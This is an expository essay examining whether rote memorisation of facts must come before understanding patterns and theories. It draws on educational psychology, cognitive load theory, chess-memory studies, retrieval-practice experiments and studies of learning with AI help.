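# Whether memorising facts must come before understanding patterns and theories

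## What is claimed, and what counts as rote learning

Teachers, psychologists and machine-learning researchers disagree about whether a learner must memorise facts before understanding the patterns and theories behind them. In schools, the dispute is about times tables, dates and vocabulary lists, and how much class time they deserve. In machine learning, the question is whether a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of internal numbers, has to store its examples before it can deal with new ones. People who think memorising must come first sometimes call it scaffolding, meaning that understanding can't be built without it but that it can be discarded afterwards. This view combines several claims that need different evidence, and people also use the term "rote learning" for several different things.

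### Facts, patterns and theories

A fact is a single item that a learner can remember on its own. For example, a child can know that 7 × 8 = 56 without knowing any other product. Another fact is that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

A pattern, or rule, is a regularity across many items that lets a learner give answers for new items. The multiplication table, for example, follows the distributive law, a × (b + c) = a × b + a × c. Someone who has forgotten 7 × 8 but remembers 7 × 5 and 7 × 3 can split the eight and add 35 + 21 to get 56. A learner who can add and knows that a × 1 = a can derive the whole table from this law, because every whole number above zero is a sum of ones. The law also gives products outside the table, such as 7 × 13 = 7 × 10 + 7 × 3 = 91.

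A theory is a small set of principles that explains why the patterns hold and applies to new kinds of case. For whole numbers the usual choice is the set of axioms that Giuseppe Peano published in 1889. In their modern form they describe the numbers as what one reaches from 0 by adding one again and again, and two lines define multiplication: a × 0 = 0, and a × (n + 1) = a × n + a. The distributive law then has a proof. It holds when c is 0, because both sides equal a × b. Suppose it holds for some number c. Then

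a × (b + c + 1) = a × (b + c) + a = a × b + a × c + a = a × b + a × (c + 1),

so it holds for c + 1 as well, and hence for every whole number. The same axioms also settle questions that have nothing to do with tables, such as whether the prime numbers ever run out (they do not).

A proof therefore derives the law from the axioms, and then the table from the law. The dispute is over whether people have to learn these in the reverse order, starting with the table.

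### Four claims in one slogan

Anyone who says that rote learning is necessary scaffolding has made at least four claims.

- The storage claim: understanding a subject requires many of its facts to be in the learner's own memory.
- The rote claim: the learner must first learn some of those facts by repetition, without grasp of their meaning.
- The order claim: the learner must learn facts before patterns and theories.
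- The removal claim: once the learner has grasped the pattern, it can drop the facts that led there, as builders take down scaffolding.

Each of these claims could be true while others are false. A carpenter may have worked out 7 × 8 on so many jobs that he now remembers it without ever having drilled it. If everyone who understood multiplication had learned the facts that way, the storage claim could still be true, but the rote claim would be false. A class might first learn to split rows of counters, then memorise the products because working them out each time is too slow for harder problems. These pupils need the stored facts, but they learned the pattern first. A child who lays out every product in counters, and only later notices that rows can be split, has learned the facts before the pattern without any rote learning.

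The rote claim can also be true when the storage claim is false. A pupil might recite the seven times table without understanding it, notice that the answers go up by seven, then forget the products and work them out when he needs them. If nobody could discover the pattern any other way, rote learning would be necessary, but people would not need to remember the products once they had found the pattern. Someone could likewise remove facts they had never memorised, by noticing the distributive law in a table on the classroom wall and then taking the table down.

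The storage and removal claims are in tension, because understanding cannot depend for long on facts that the learner can safely forget. The psychologist Jerome Bruner asserted in 1960 that people can safely forget most specifics as long as they can reconstruct them from general ideas. In *Meaningful Learning and Retention* (1961), the educational psychologist David Ausubel and his colleague Donald Fitzgerald replied that relatively little school knowledge works this way. They argued that new material is more often related to what a pupil knows than derivable from it, and that a pupil who keeps only the general idea has usually lost something. They gave no figure for "relatively little", but the distinction is a good one. It is also a reason not to rely too heavily on examples from arithmetic, since a pupil can work out a forgotten product but cannot work out from general principles that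 Canberra is the capital of Australia.

### Rote learning and its neighbours

Rote learning is learning by repetition without linking the material to what it means or to what one already knows. Keith Taber's glossary entry *rote learning* gives the example of a pupil who can recite Pythagoras' theorem word for word but cannot apply it. Ausubel contrasted rote learning with "meaningful" learning, which requires material that connects sensibly with ideas the learner already has, and a learner who sets out to connect it. So no fact is rote in itself. One child may learn "seven eights are fifty-six" as a string of sounds, while another learns it as a statement about seven rows of eight.

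Some cases are borderline. *David Ausubel's Notion of Meaningful Learning* describes a man who remembers a telephone number because part of it matches the aircraft he usually flies in and the rest matches the score of a school basketball game. He has linked the number to things he knows, so he is not learning by repetition alone. But the links are coincidences, and Ausubel wanted less arbitrary connections.

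Two of Ausubel's experiments suggest that the distinction matters. When people learn lists, similar material studied just before tends to interfere. Yet Ausubel and Elias Blake found in 1958 that recent study of a text on Christianity did not harm the learning or retention of a passage on Buddhism. In 1960 Ausubel gave undergraduates a short, abstract introduction before an unfamiliar text, and they learned and retained the text better than students whose introduction lacked the general ideas. The second result is some evidence against a strict claim that facts must come first, because the general ideas came first and helped students learn the particulars. It does not refute the claim, since undergraduates already know many facts.

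The cognitive psychologist Daniel Willingham argues in *Inflexible Knowledge* (2002), a column for the American Federation of Teachers, that what teachers deplore as rote is more often inflexible knowledge, which the learner understands only in terms of the examples that came with it. A pupil may see that 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 both make 7 but fail to see why a cash register gives the same total whatever order the shopping goes through. Willingham reserves "rote" for cases like the pupil who had memorised only the sound of "imaginary line" and defined the equator as "a managerie lion running around the Earth".

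Willingham's longer example is a student who has learned classical conditioning from Pavlov's dog, which heard a bell before each meal until the bell alone made it salivate. She recognises the same process in a cat that comes to its water bowl when a red light goes on. She doesn't recognise it in a child who sleeps on a pad that sounds an alarm when wet, and who in time wakes before the alarm, although this is also classical conditioning, with the full bladder corresponding to the bell. She has not merely memorised a definition, because then she would not have recognised the cat example either.

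Willingham's student is imaginary, but he supports the example with an experiment that Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak published in 1983. They asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way. About 10 per cent found the answer, which is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. The experimenters told everyone else the solution and then posed a problem about a general who must take a fortress, where the mined roads let only small groups pass. Only 30 per cent solved it, but 90 per cent did when given the hint that the first problem might help. So most of them had understood the idea well enough to use it, but had associated it only with rays and tumours.

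Willingham concludes that inflexible knowledge is the normal first stage of expertise, and that more knowledge, examples and practice make it more flexible. This is a version of the order claim, but he rejects the rote claim, saying that teachers should prevent rote knowledge where they can. His evidence that knowledge becomes flexible in this way is weaker than his evidence that it starts out inflexible. He cites a 1981 study by Michelene Chi and colleagues in which expert physicists sorted problems by principle, such as the conservation of energy, while novices sorted them by whether they featured springs or inclined planes. But physicists differ from novices in many ways besides the number of facts and examples they have met.

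Supporters and critics of rote learning alike commonly confuse it with repetition. A child who goes over the seven times table every morning, knowing what seven rows of eight look like, is repeating but not learning by rote. Watts and McNaught (2012), in *Rote is an essential feature of teaching and learning*, argue that pupils must master some things for immediate use, particularly the facts and experiences on which concepts rest. This argument makes both the storage and order claims. But it gives no reason why pupils should not understand the facts while mastering them, so it does not require rote learning, despite the paper's title.

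The word has lately come to describe a style of teaching as well. In October 2026 Melissa Haley wrote of a return to rote in the education blog *EduResearch Matters*. Downes (2026), in *Rote is back. Or at least something very like it*, quotes her description of teaching built on "tightly controlled sequences, pre-determined lessons, fixed pacing" and little room to respond to pupils. Her complaint may be fair, but it concerns who decides what happens in the lesson. That does not determine whether pupils understand what they are taught, since a scripted lesson can explain the distributive law with diagrams and a free-ranging one can leave a pupil with a phrase he does not understand.

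Defenders of explicit teaching (direct explanation followed by practice) object when critics dismiss what it conveys as "rote" or "facts". Ashman (2026) makes this objection in *Curios of the week #190*, citing Ouhao Chen, Nadine Marcus and John Sweller in support. They argue from cognitive load theory, which explains learning in terms of the narrow limits of working memory, that understanding is not a separate faculty and arises as people combine many connected items into single units. Ashman takes this to mean that there is no understanding without the knowledge that makes it up. This is about the strongest form of the storage claim, but someone can accept it and still think that chanting without comprehension wastes time.

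### What scaffolding first meant

The word "scaffolding" entered psychology as a name for a tutor's help, not for memorised facts. *The Metaphor of Scaffolding* (Stone, 1998) traces it to a 1976 paper in which David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross described a tutor helping young children assemble a pyramid puzzle from wooden blocks. The tutor took charge of the parts of the task that were beyond the child, so that the child could concentrate on the rest. Wood, Bruner and Ross listed six kinds of help: winning the child's interest, cutting down the number of choices, keeping the goal in view, pointing out what mattered, containing frustration and demonstrating a solution.

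On this account, the tutor's help is removed and the child keeps everything it has learned. Wood, Bruner and Ross also held that "comprehension of the solution must precede production", meaning that the child needs some grasp of what it is trying to achieve before it can achieve it alone. A teacher who has pupils memorise first and understand later is doing something close to the reverse. The slogan about rote learning keeps the image of a builder's scaffolding but not the psychological meaning, which the term has also lost elsewhere. Pea (2004), who was a student in Bruner's laboratory when the term was new, complained in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts* that it had grown so broad as to become unclear.

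The evidence for scaffolding in its original sense has weakened too. In 1978 Wood and two colleagues taught 32 three-year-olds, eight to a group, and reported that children did far better afterwards when the tutor gave more help after each failure and less after each success. Smit and colleagues (2025), in *What it takes to tutor*, repeated the experiment and could not reproduce the benefit. According to Hendrick's *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, the new study had 285 children, and those whose tutors followed the rule did no better than children who got demonstrations, verbal instruction or help that alternated mechanically between least and most. The result is evidence against one rule for adjusting help. Neither experiment has any bearing on memorised facts, so the original result should not be used to support memorising them.

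### The order claim, old and new

The claim about order is much older than the metaphor. In *Posterior Analytics*, Aristotle asks how people come to know the first principles from which proofs start. He thinks people are not born knowing these principles and cannot prove them, since any proof would already depend on them. His answer starts with perception, which in some animals leaves an impression that persists as memory. Many memories of the same thing make up a single experience, and from experience comes the universal, "the one beside the many", which is the starting point of craft and science. He compares the process to a rout in battle, in which one soldier stops and makes a stand, then another, until the formation is whole again.

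In Aristotle's account, particulars come before principles and must be remembered, but not through drill. The learner meets the same kind of thing repeatedly and retains it. Aristotle also softens the contrast between particular and general by holding that even perception has universal content, so that in seeing Callias, one takes in a man. He says little about how a universal arises from many memories, beyond the image of the rout and the remark that the soul "is so constituted as to be capable of this process". *Αἴσθησις, Ἐμπειρία, and the Advent of Universals in Posterior Analytics II 19* (2010; the Greek words mean perception and experience) interprets "experience" as an ability to form expectations about new members of a kind from memories of old ones, before one has a concept of the kind. If that is right, Aristotle put a stage of grasping patterns between the facts and the theory.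 Francis Bacon later turned a related idea into a method for science.

Classical schools today teach by a version of the claim that facts must come first. In *In an AI-dominated world, schools must focus on real intelligence*, an opinion piece in *Newsweek*, Stout (2026) describes the three stages used at the Colorado schools he directs. Pupils acquire facts in the grammar stage, draw connections and test reasoning in the logic stage, and then move on to rhetoric. Grammar is "only the foundation", he writes, and the value of education lies in the two later stages. He is less firm about whether pupils must memorise the facts. He says AI can help with grammar-stage tasks such as checking a date or finding a source, though he sees no role for it in the younger grades, and a pupil who has looked up a date has not yet learned it. Stout presents the stages as a tradition and a practice, and does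 not compare pupils who followed this order with pupils who followed another.

### The vocabulary of machine learning

Such comparisons can be cleaner in experiments on neural networks, because the experimenter controls everything the learner meets. A network learns from examples called training data. During training, a procedure compares the network's answers with the correct ones and adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error, usually over many passes through the data. The experimenter holds back other examples, called test data, until after training.

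Suppose a program is trained on eighty of the hundred products from 1 × 1 to 10 × 10, and the other twenty are held back. A program that only stores the eighty will answer those correctly but can't work out the rest, while one that has found the distributive law can answer all hundred. Generalisation is correct performance on cases that were not in the training material, so only the held-back products can reveal it. It also matters which products are held back. If 8 × 7 stays in the training data, a program that has learned only that order makes no difference will get 7 × 8 right, so a test of the distributive law has to hold back both. And a program might answer every held-back product and still fail on 7 × 13, much as Willingham's student could manage the cat but not the child in bed.

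Language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually learn in two steps. In pretraining, the model predicts each next piece of a very large body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's numerical parameters to make the actual continuation more probable. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set, such as questions paired with good answers. Ordinary pretraining text mixes facts and explanations rather than separating them into a grammar stage and a logic stage, so the statement that seven eights are fifty-six may appear on the same page as an explanation of why.

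## Why reasoning depends on facts held in memory

The best-known argument for the storage claim starts from a limit on how much a person can think about at once. Working memory consists of the few items that someone can hold and manipulate at one moment, as when adding 47 and 38 without paper. The psychologist George Miller put the limit at about seven items in 1956, and Nelson Cowan lowered it to about four in a 2001 review. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

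- Working memory holds only a few items.
- Many ideas join more items than that, and a person has to consider them together to understand the idea.
- A group of items that a person has stored in long-term memory, called a chunk, takes up only one place in working memory.
- So people can understand such ideas only with the help of knowledge they have already stored.

The number 1914191819391945, for example, has sixteen digits, which is too many to remember after one reading. Someone who knows when the two world wars began and ended can remember it as four years, or even as two wars.

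Learning chunks does not seem to enlarge working memory itself. In 1980 Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported on a student who had spent more than 230 hours practising the recall of random digits. His span rose from seven digits to 79. He was a keen runner and remembered some digits as running times, such as 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When the experimenters switched to letters, his span fell back to about six.

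The educational psychologist John Sweller has built cognitive load theory on these ideas since the 1980s. *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 1998) describes a limited working memory and an "effectively unlimited" long-term memory that holds schemas, which are organised bodies of knowledge that a person can use as a unit. The theory has greatly influenced schools. The NSW Department of Education's *Cognitive load theory* (2017), a review for Australian teachers, quotes the education researcher Dylan Wiliam calling the theory "the single most important thing for teachers to know".

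### Counting what a learner has to hold

Material can be hard because there is a lot of it, or because its parts affect one another. Hendrick (2026), in *Is Understanding Just "Remembering in Disguise"?*, compares nine French nouns with nine elements of an equation. A pupil can learn that *le chat* means "the cat" without thinking about *le chien*, so the list puts little strain on working memory. In an equation, the sign in front of a term determines what the pupil must do with it, so he has to consider both together. Cognitive load theorists call this dependence between parts element interactivity, and they estimate it by counting the elements a learner must process at the same time.

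A pupil can solve 3x = 9 by writing 3x/3 = 9/3 and then x = 3. The equation and these two steps contain fifteen symbols, and for a complete novice each one is a separate element. To understand the solution, he has to see that the 3 under the x cancels the 3 in front of it, and that the 3 under the 9 is there because both sides must stay equal. If he can hold four items in mind at once, he has to group the symbols into chunks averaging nearly four each. A pupil who has learned to divide both sides by the number in front of x can treat the whole procedure as one element.

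The count is rough because what makes up one element depends on what the learner already knows, which researchers have to estimate from tests or teachers' judgements. The symbols also stay on the page, so the novice doesn't have to keep all fifteen in his head.

The experienced pupil in the example has stored a fact or two, such as 9 ÷ 3 = 3, but the chunk that helps him most is a rule. The limits of working memory are therefore a reason to think that understanding needs stored knowledge of some kind, but they don't show how much of that knowledge has to consist of facts.

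### Chess positions and baseball games

The most famous evidence for chunks comes from chess. For *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed positions to a master, a good amateur and a beginner for five seconds each, and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. In positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about sixteen correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. With randomly arranged pieces, the master did no better than the beginner. A generally better memory would have helped him with both kinds of board, so his advantage came from recognising familiar arrangements.

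Chase and Simon also timed the players as they put the pieces down. The players tended to place several pieces quickly, then pause for more than two seconds before the next few. Pieces in the same burst were usually connected, for example because one defended another or they stood side by side. Chase and Simon inferred that each burst was a chunk.

The 1973 experiment tested only three players, and later work corrected its result. In 1996 Fernand Gobet and Simon reviewed experiments in which players saw random positions for between three and ten seconds. Strong players usually kept some advantage, though a much smaller one than on real positions. Gobet and Simon explained that a random board contains a few familiar groupings by chance, and that a player who knows more groupings will recognise more of them. This finding makes the chunk theory more plausible, because a master who has stored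 thousands of patterns should have a small advantage even on random boards. When Gobet and Simon repeated the 1973 experiment in 1998, they found the same two-second pauses, but the masters' chunks were considerably larger than before.

All these experiments measured recall, however. A player who can take in a position at a glance has more working memory free to think about the next move, but remembering where the pieces stand is not the same as understanding the position.

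Donna Recht and Lauren Leslie came closer to testing understanding in 1988. They chose 64 junior high school pupils, 16 for each combination of good or poor reading and high or low knowledge of baseball. Every pupil read an account of half an inning, re-enacted it by moving figures, and retold it in words. Later the pupils summarised the account and sorted its sentences by importance. Those who knew baseball did better on every measure, and poor readers who knew the game did better than good readers who didn't.

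A likely reason is that writers leave out what they expect readers to know. A writer who reports that a runner scored from third base on a long fly ball seldom explains that runners may set off once a fielder has caught the ball. A reader who doesn't know this rule can memorise the sequence of events but can't see why the run counted. But Recht and Leslie could not assign pupils to know baseball, and the pupils who knew it may also have been more interested in the story.

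A larger study suggests that a few facts may not be enough. In 2019 Tenaha O'Reilly, Zuowei Wang and John Sabatini reported on 3,534 high school students who took a test of background knowledge and then a reading test about ecology. Comprehension rose only slightly with knowledge up to a certain level, and steeply above it. Able students probably do well on both tests, so some of this relationship may not be due to knowledge.

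### The Core Knowledge lotteries

Researchers can avoid this problem when chance decides who gets the knowledge, as it sometimes does in school admission lotteries. Core Knowledge is an American curriculum that teaches a planned sequence of history, geography, science and literature from kindergarten onwards. Its founder, E. D. Hirsch, argued that children read badly when they know too little about the subject. David Grissmer and colleagues (2023), including Willingham, followed 2,310 children whose parents had entered them in fourteen kindergarten lotteries for nine Colorado charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. All nine schools used the curriculum.

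From third to sixth grade, children who had won a place scored 0.241 standard deviations higher in reading and English than those who had lost. Many winners went to other schools, so this figure understates the effect of attending. The study's estimate of that effect is 0.473 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 68th percentile. It is the difference in scores divided by how much winning raised a child's chance of attending, which the two figures imply was about 51 percentage points. In science, which the state tested in fifth grade, the effect of attending was 0.30 standard deviations.

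A lottery makes the winners and losers comparable, but the winners received a whole school, including different teachers and classmates, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the curriculum. The researchers also used a new method to correct for two biases they believed they had found in kindergarten lotteries, so the estimates depend partly on whether that correction is right.

Most of the families lived in middle- or high-income districts. The effects were much larger at one school in a low-income district, about 1.3 standard deviations in English and 1.0 in mathematics, but a single school is not enough to generalise from. The study is good evidence that these schools improved reading, and moderate evidence that general knowledge was the reason. It is not evidence for drilling facts, because the children learned them in connected lessons about subjects such as history and science.

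### Whether understanding is only chunked knowledge

Chen, Marcus and Sweller (2026) go further than any of these experiments by denying that understanding is a separate faculty. In the conclusion that Ashman quotes, they say it follows "automatically and naturally" as people chunk the material. In their view, a pupil who has properly combined the parts of the equation needs no further step to understand it.

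Chen, Marcus and Sweller regard facts held in memory as necessary but not sufficient for understanding. In a passage Hendrick quotes, they accept that a beginner may get no further than memorising each element by rote, and so fail to put the elements together. Hendrick's example is a student who can list facts about the First World War but cannot say why any of them mattered.

Chunking alone does not explain understanding, because people can also chunk a procedure they don't understand. A pupil may learn "move the number across and divide" so well that he solves 3x = 9 without effort, yet have no idea why the method works. He has still combined interacting elements into one unit. Chen, Marcus and Sweller could reply that his chunk lacks the reasons for the procedure, but then understanding also depends on what a chunk contains.

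Slava Kalyuga, one of Sweller's collaborators, made a similar distinction. *How Much Complexity Can One Theory Take?*, an essay on the theory's history, describes how he argued in 2015 that the theory should be narrowed to the learning of particular procedures. In his example, a novice who tries to solve 2x = 10 by testing one value of x after another is unlikely to learn an efficient method, but may discover how the two sides depend on each other. Kalyuga thought people need this to understand the problem. Sweller was not persuaded by the experiments that had led Kalyuga to this view, and objected that one team had changed more than one thing at a time.

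Chen, Marcus and Sweller also make their teaching advice conditional on cognitive load theory being valid. In the same year, Sortwell, Gkintoni and colleagues (2026) argued in *Beyond Cognitive Load Theory* that the theory is incomplete as a general framework for schools. They accept that working memory is limited and that the theory has contributed to guided instruction. But they dispute that working memory is a rigid bottleneck, citing brain-imaging studies in which working memory tasks engage a wide network that changes with the task. They add that capacity varies with strategy and motivation, and that lessons designed to keep difficulty low may give children too little practice in managing it.

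The imaging evidence barely weakens the storage claim. A widely distributed network can still have a small capacity, and the runner used a strategy to recall 79 digits while the span for unfamiliar material stayed the same. The complaint about scope is stronger. Downes (2026) welcomed an article that makes the same complaint and calls the theory "radically incomplete" because children's learning also has emotional and social sides. *Cognitive load, affect, and regulatory strategies* proposes bringing emotion into the theory by counting its demands on working memory as another kind of load.

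Sweller conceded in a 2012 interview that cognitive load theory was not a theory of everything and did not explain motivation. A bored pupil may never learn the facts, but that is no reason to think he could understand the subject without them.

A more serious worry is whether researchers can test cognitive load theory at all. Sweller and his colleagues once included "germane load" in the theory, meaning mental effort that helps learning. Sweller effectively dropped it in 2010 because researchers were using it to explain any teaching method that worked, which made the theory impossible to refute. Bokhove (2026), in *Why cognitive load may be less important than you think*, advises teachers to treat the theory only as a rule of thumb, and one of his objections is that load is hard to measure. Ashman (2026), in *Christian Bokhove's Cognitive Load Theory schtick*, replies that researchers can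 test the theory's predictions about teaching without measuring load, as he did for his own doctorate. This is a fair defence of the teaching methods but a weaker defence of the theory's explanation for why they work, since a method can work for reasons unrelated to load.

The limits of working memory, the existence of chunks and the studies of reading can support the claim that reasoning depends on facts held in memory, even without the full theory. Critics have not overturned any of the three.

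### Why storage does not imply rote learning

All of this evidence is consistent with people understanding facts as they memorise them. Chess players mostly acquire their chunks by playing and studying games, where each arrangement has a purpose. A castled king behind three pawns is a familiar group because the pawns protect the king. The master lost nearly all his advantage on random positions, which are much closer to meaningless material. The runner also made his digits memorable by linking them to race times he already understood.

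Some cognitive load theorists argue for rote learning in the hardest cases, where material has so many interacting elements that a novice cannot take in the elements and their relations together. They think the novice may have to memorise the elements separately and combine them later. Hendrick also defends this order, writing that a pupil cannot connect the dots without having any.

But learning elements one at a time is different from learning them by rote. A pupil can come to understand one element, the equals sign, by balancing weights on a scale before he has seen an equation. The argument for memorising first is most convincing for arbitrary labels, such as Na for sodium, because a beginner has little to connect them with. Even then, the pupil may already know something about sodium, so repetition need not come before all understanding.

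Teachers can also introduce the whole before the parts. Jeroen van Merriënboer, who later worked with Sweller, designed a programming course in which beginners started with simple but complete programs. They worked out what the programs could do and changed them, and the teacher explained each command only when they needed it. According to *How Much Complexity Can One Theory Take?*, he often got better results from these tasks than from asking students to study and imitate examples. He did not compare them with a course that drilled the commands first, so this is only modest evidence against the claim that facts must come first. But it does show that beginners can make progress on a complex task while they are still learning its elements.

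Experience of many cases also does not guarantee that a learner will notice the pattern. In one of Sweller's early experiments, undergraduates had to turn one number into another using only two moves, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 69. He had chosen the numbers so that alternating the moves always worked. For example, 54 becomes 162, then 93, then 279, then 210. Most participants never discovered the rule. They compared each result with the target, multiplying if it was too small and subtracting if it was too large. In this example, that method also reaches 210, but in six moves instead of four (162, 486, 417, 348, 279, 210). Sweller argued that attention to the target left people unable to notice what their successful moves had in common. If he is right, noticing a pattern depends on what learners attend to as well as how many cases they meet.

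### Looking facts up instead

Willingham pointed out that someone who can look up almost any fact in seconds still needs knowledge to understand what they find, which answers an obvious objection to the storage claim. He was speaking in an interview with a Chinese education outlet, which the news site Huxiu republished as *对话认知心理学家* ("a conversation with a cognitive psychologist") (2026). Someone who knows no Sanskrit gains nothing from having Sanskrit texts online, and even with a translation, they would need to know something about the subject.

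Willingham also argues that looking facts up interrupts reading. Readers use what they know to connect one sentence with the next, usually without noticing. Asking ChatGPT for every missing connection would take too long and break their train of thought. This fits the account of working memory, because readers must hold a fact from a screen among the few items in mind before they can reason with it, and the search itself uses some of that limited capacity.

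He also finds that he can use AI confidently in his own field because he notices bad answers even when they sound right. In other fields, he is wary of trusting its answers. This point depends partly on how often AI systems make mistakes, so it may weaken as they improve. His point about comprehension would still hold, since even a perfectly accurate answer is useless to someone who can't understand it.

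Reasoning also requires knowing what to look for. *You Cannot Offload Understanding* gives the example of confounds, which are outside factors that can distort a study's result. Readers can look up a particular confound only if it has occurred to them that there might be one. An AI system could raise the possibility unasked, but the reader would still have to judge whether it mattered in that case.

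Virtuelle Akademie's *Knowledge Is Not Information* considers a stronger objection, that AI systems might find information, evaluate it and act on it without any person taking part. People might then not need to understand the subject at all, but that would not make it possible to understand the subject without stored knowledge.

Experiments suggest that external aids help people with the task at hand but can reduce what they learn from it. In *The Relationship Between Cognitive Offloading and the Transient Information Effect*, Chen, Allen and Waterman (2026) describe how writing information down, or otherwise moving it out of the head, helps people perform a task by reducing mental demands. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that handing mental work to AI may also affect how people acquire knowledge.

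KQED's *Recent studies on the Google effect* describes a 2021 experiment in which people who attempted a programming task before using Google did better than people who could search immediately. The benefit was larger for those with programming experience. This suggests that stored knowledge and searching work best together, at least when people draw on their knowledge first.

The clearest measurement of how much less pupils learn when AI gives them answers comes from *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics with their usual notes and textbooks, with an ordinary chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4, or with a version designed to give hints instead of answers. During practice, the chat group scored 48 per cent higher than the pupils without AI, and the hint group scored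 127 per cent higher. All the pupils then took an exam without AI. The chat group scored 17 per cent lower than the pupils who had practised without AI, while the hint group scored about the same as those pupils.

Access to answers had therefore raised the chat group's scores without leaving them able to solve the problems alone. The hint group had to work out the answers themselves, and their exam scores did not fall, which suggests that the harm came from how the pupils used the AI. But the exam tested problem solving, so its results do not separate the loss due to missing facts from the loss due to missing practice with the methods.

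## Whether practising facts first improves inference

Experiments on retrieval practice (learning by recalling material instead of rereading it) can separate the effect of practising facts from that of practising reasoning. Some learners take quizzes on the facts, others take quizzes that require reasoning, and everyone later takes a test of both.

The idea that fact quizzes should come first owes much to Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of educational goals that Benjamin Bloom and colleagues published in 1956. Teachers usually see it as a pyramid, with knowledge at the base and skills such as application, analysis and evaluation above it. Bloom and his colleagues held that students must master each level before reaching the next. Learning and the Brain's *Factual Knowledge Must (Not?) Precede Higher Order Thinking* quotes Willingham's version of the idea, that "factual knowledge must precede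 skill".

### Fact quizzes and reasoning quizzes

The psychologist Pooja Agarwal tested the facts-first order by varying the kind of question students practised. In *Retrieval practice & Bloom's taxonomy* (2019), she reported that "higher-order" quizzes, which require reasoning, raised scores on later higher-order tests, while fact quizzes did not. Her 2011 dissertation, *Examining the Relationship Between Fact Learning and Higher Order Learning*, describes in detail three experiments with the same designs.

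In the first, 48 college students read eight passages of about a thousand words. Each gave both sides of a controversy, such as whether welfare does more harm than good. The students then reread two passages, took a fact quiz on two others and a higher-order quiz on another two, and did nothing more with the last two. A fact question asked for a key idea in the passage, such as an author's main reason for opposing welfare. A higher-order question asked for something the passage did not state, such as how that author would react to losing a job and needing welfare (by refusing it and looking for work). Every question had four options, and the students saw the correct answer after each response. Two days later, they took a fact test on half the passages and a higher-order test on the other half, with the quiz questions reworded.

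Another 48 students took part in the second experiment, which added repeated quizzes and a condition with one quiz of each kind. Agarwal ran the third at a middle school in the American Midwest, where 88 sixth-grade pupils completed every stage. They studied textbook chapters on the Russian Revolution and the Second World War and took three quizzes on each. All the quiz questions on one chapter were higher-order, while half of those on the other chapter were fact questions. The final test also included questions that had not appeared in the pupils' quizzes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the final tests.

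| Experiment | Practice | Fact test | Higher-order test |
|---|---|---|---|
| College, first | Read once | 54 | 44 |
| | Read twice | 54 | 49 |
| | One fact quiz | 78 | 46 |
| | One higher-order quiz | 53 | 72 |
| College, second | Two fact quizzes | 90 | 48 |
| | One higher-order quiz | 54 | 77 |
| | Two higher-order quizzes | 53 | 85 |
| | One quiz of each kind | 78 | 71 |
| School | No quiz | 64 | 56 |
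| | Three higher-order quizzes | 64 | 75 |
| | Three mixed quizzes | 91 | 82 |

Students who took two fact quizzes answered 90 per cent of the fact questions correctly, but only 48 per cent of the higher-order questions. Students in the first experiment had done about as well on the higher-order questions after only reading the passages.

The second experiment also contains a direct test of order. Of the students who took one quiz of each kind, half began with the facts and half with the higher-order questions, and the order made no detectable difference to their final scores. With only 24 students in each half, though, Agarwal could have missed a modest effect.

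The school results favour fact practice slightly more than the college results do. Pupils scored 82 per cent on higher-order questions after mixed quizzes and 75 per cent after purely higher-order ones, but the difference was not statistically significant after Agarwal corrected for multiple comparisons. She did not give the pupils fact-only quizzes, so the finding that fact practice alone does not help comes only from the college students.

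Agarwal also asked the college students to rate the mental effort of each question from 1 to 9. Willingham argues that well-practised facts leave more working memory free for complex thinking. If so, fact quizzes should have reduced the effort of higher-order questions. In the first experiment, fact quizzes lowered the average rating for fact questions to 3.72, compared with 4.91 for passages read once. But the average for higher-order questions was 4.97, close to the 5.18 for passages read once and the 4.80 for passages read twice. These ratings are crude, but they are consistent with the test scores.

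### How far the results reach

The gains from higher-order quizzes are less impressive than they look. Nebel notes in *Retrieval Practice and Bloom's Taxonomy* that the quiz and test questions were extremely similar. They were reworded for the college students and identical for the school pupils, so people may have remembered some answers instead of reasoning again. Agarwal thought that if memory for the questions had been a serious problem, scores would have reached 80 to 100 per cent across the conditions. But people who remembered only some of the answers would gain less. In the second experiment, students who repeated a higher-order quiz in the same session, having just seen the correct answers, improved from 49 to 83 per cent.

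This objection does not apply to the result for fact quizzes, because those quizzes did not give away the answers to the higher-order questions. But Agarwal did not pair each higher-order question with the facts needed to answer it, so some students may have practised facts in the fact quizzes that were of little use.

Studies with a closer match have found more benefit. In experiments that Andrew Butler published in 2010, people read six passages, then restudied half of them and took repeated tests on the facts and concepts in the others. A week later, they did better on new inference questions about the passages they had been tested on. In one experiment, the new questions came from another subject. For example, people who had learned how bats' wings differ from birds' had to apply this to aircraft design. They still scored 24 percentage points higher after repeated testing than after repeated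 study. At the school that Agarwal later used, Mark McDaniel and colleagues found that quizzes on definitions also helped pupils answer questions that applied the terms. Practising facts can therefore help with reasoning, but Agarwal's experiments are good evidence that it does not do so automatically.

None of this refutes the storage claim. In the college experiments everyone read the passages before taking a quiz, and students who had practised only higher-order questions still answered about half the fact questions correctly two days later. Agarwal compared students who had practised the facts to different degrees, and none had to reason without having seen the facts. *Learning and the Brain* makes a related point, suggesting that the difference between Agarwal's two kinds of question may not be the difference between knowledge and skill that Willingham means in his principle.

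The school pupils came closer to reasoning without the facts because they took their first quiz on each chapter before reading it. They scored 38 per cent, when guessing would have given about 25 per cent. After reading the chapter and attending the lessons, they scored 71 per cent. Some of this improvement may have come from seeing the answers in the first quiz, but the low starting score fits the idea that pupils needed to know something about the Russian Revolution before they could reason about it.

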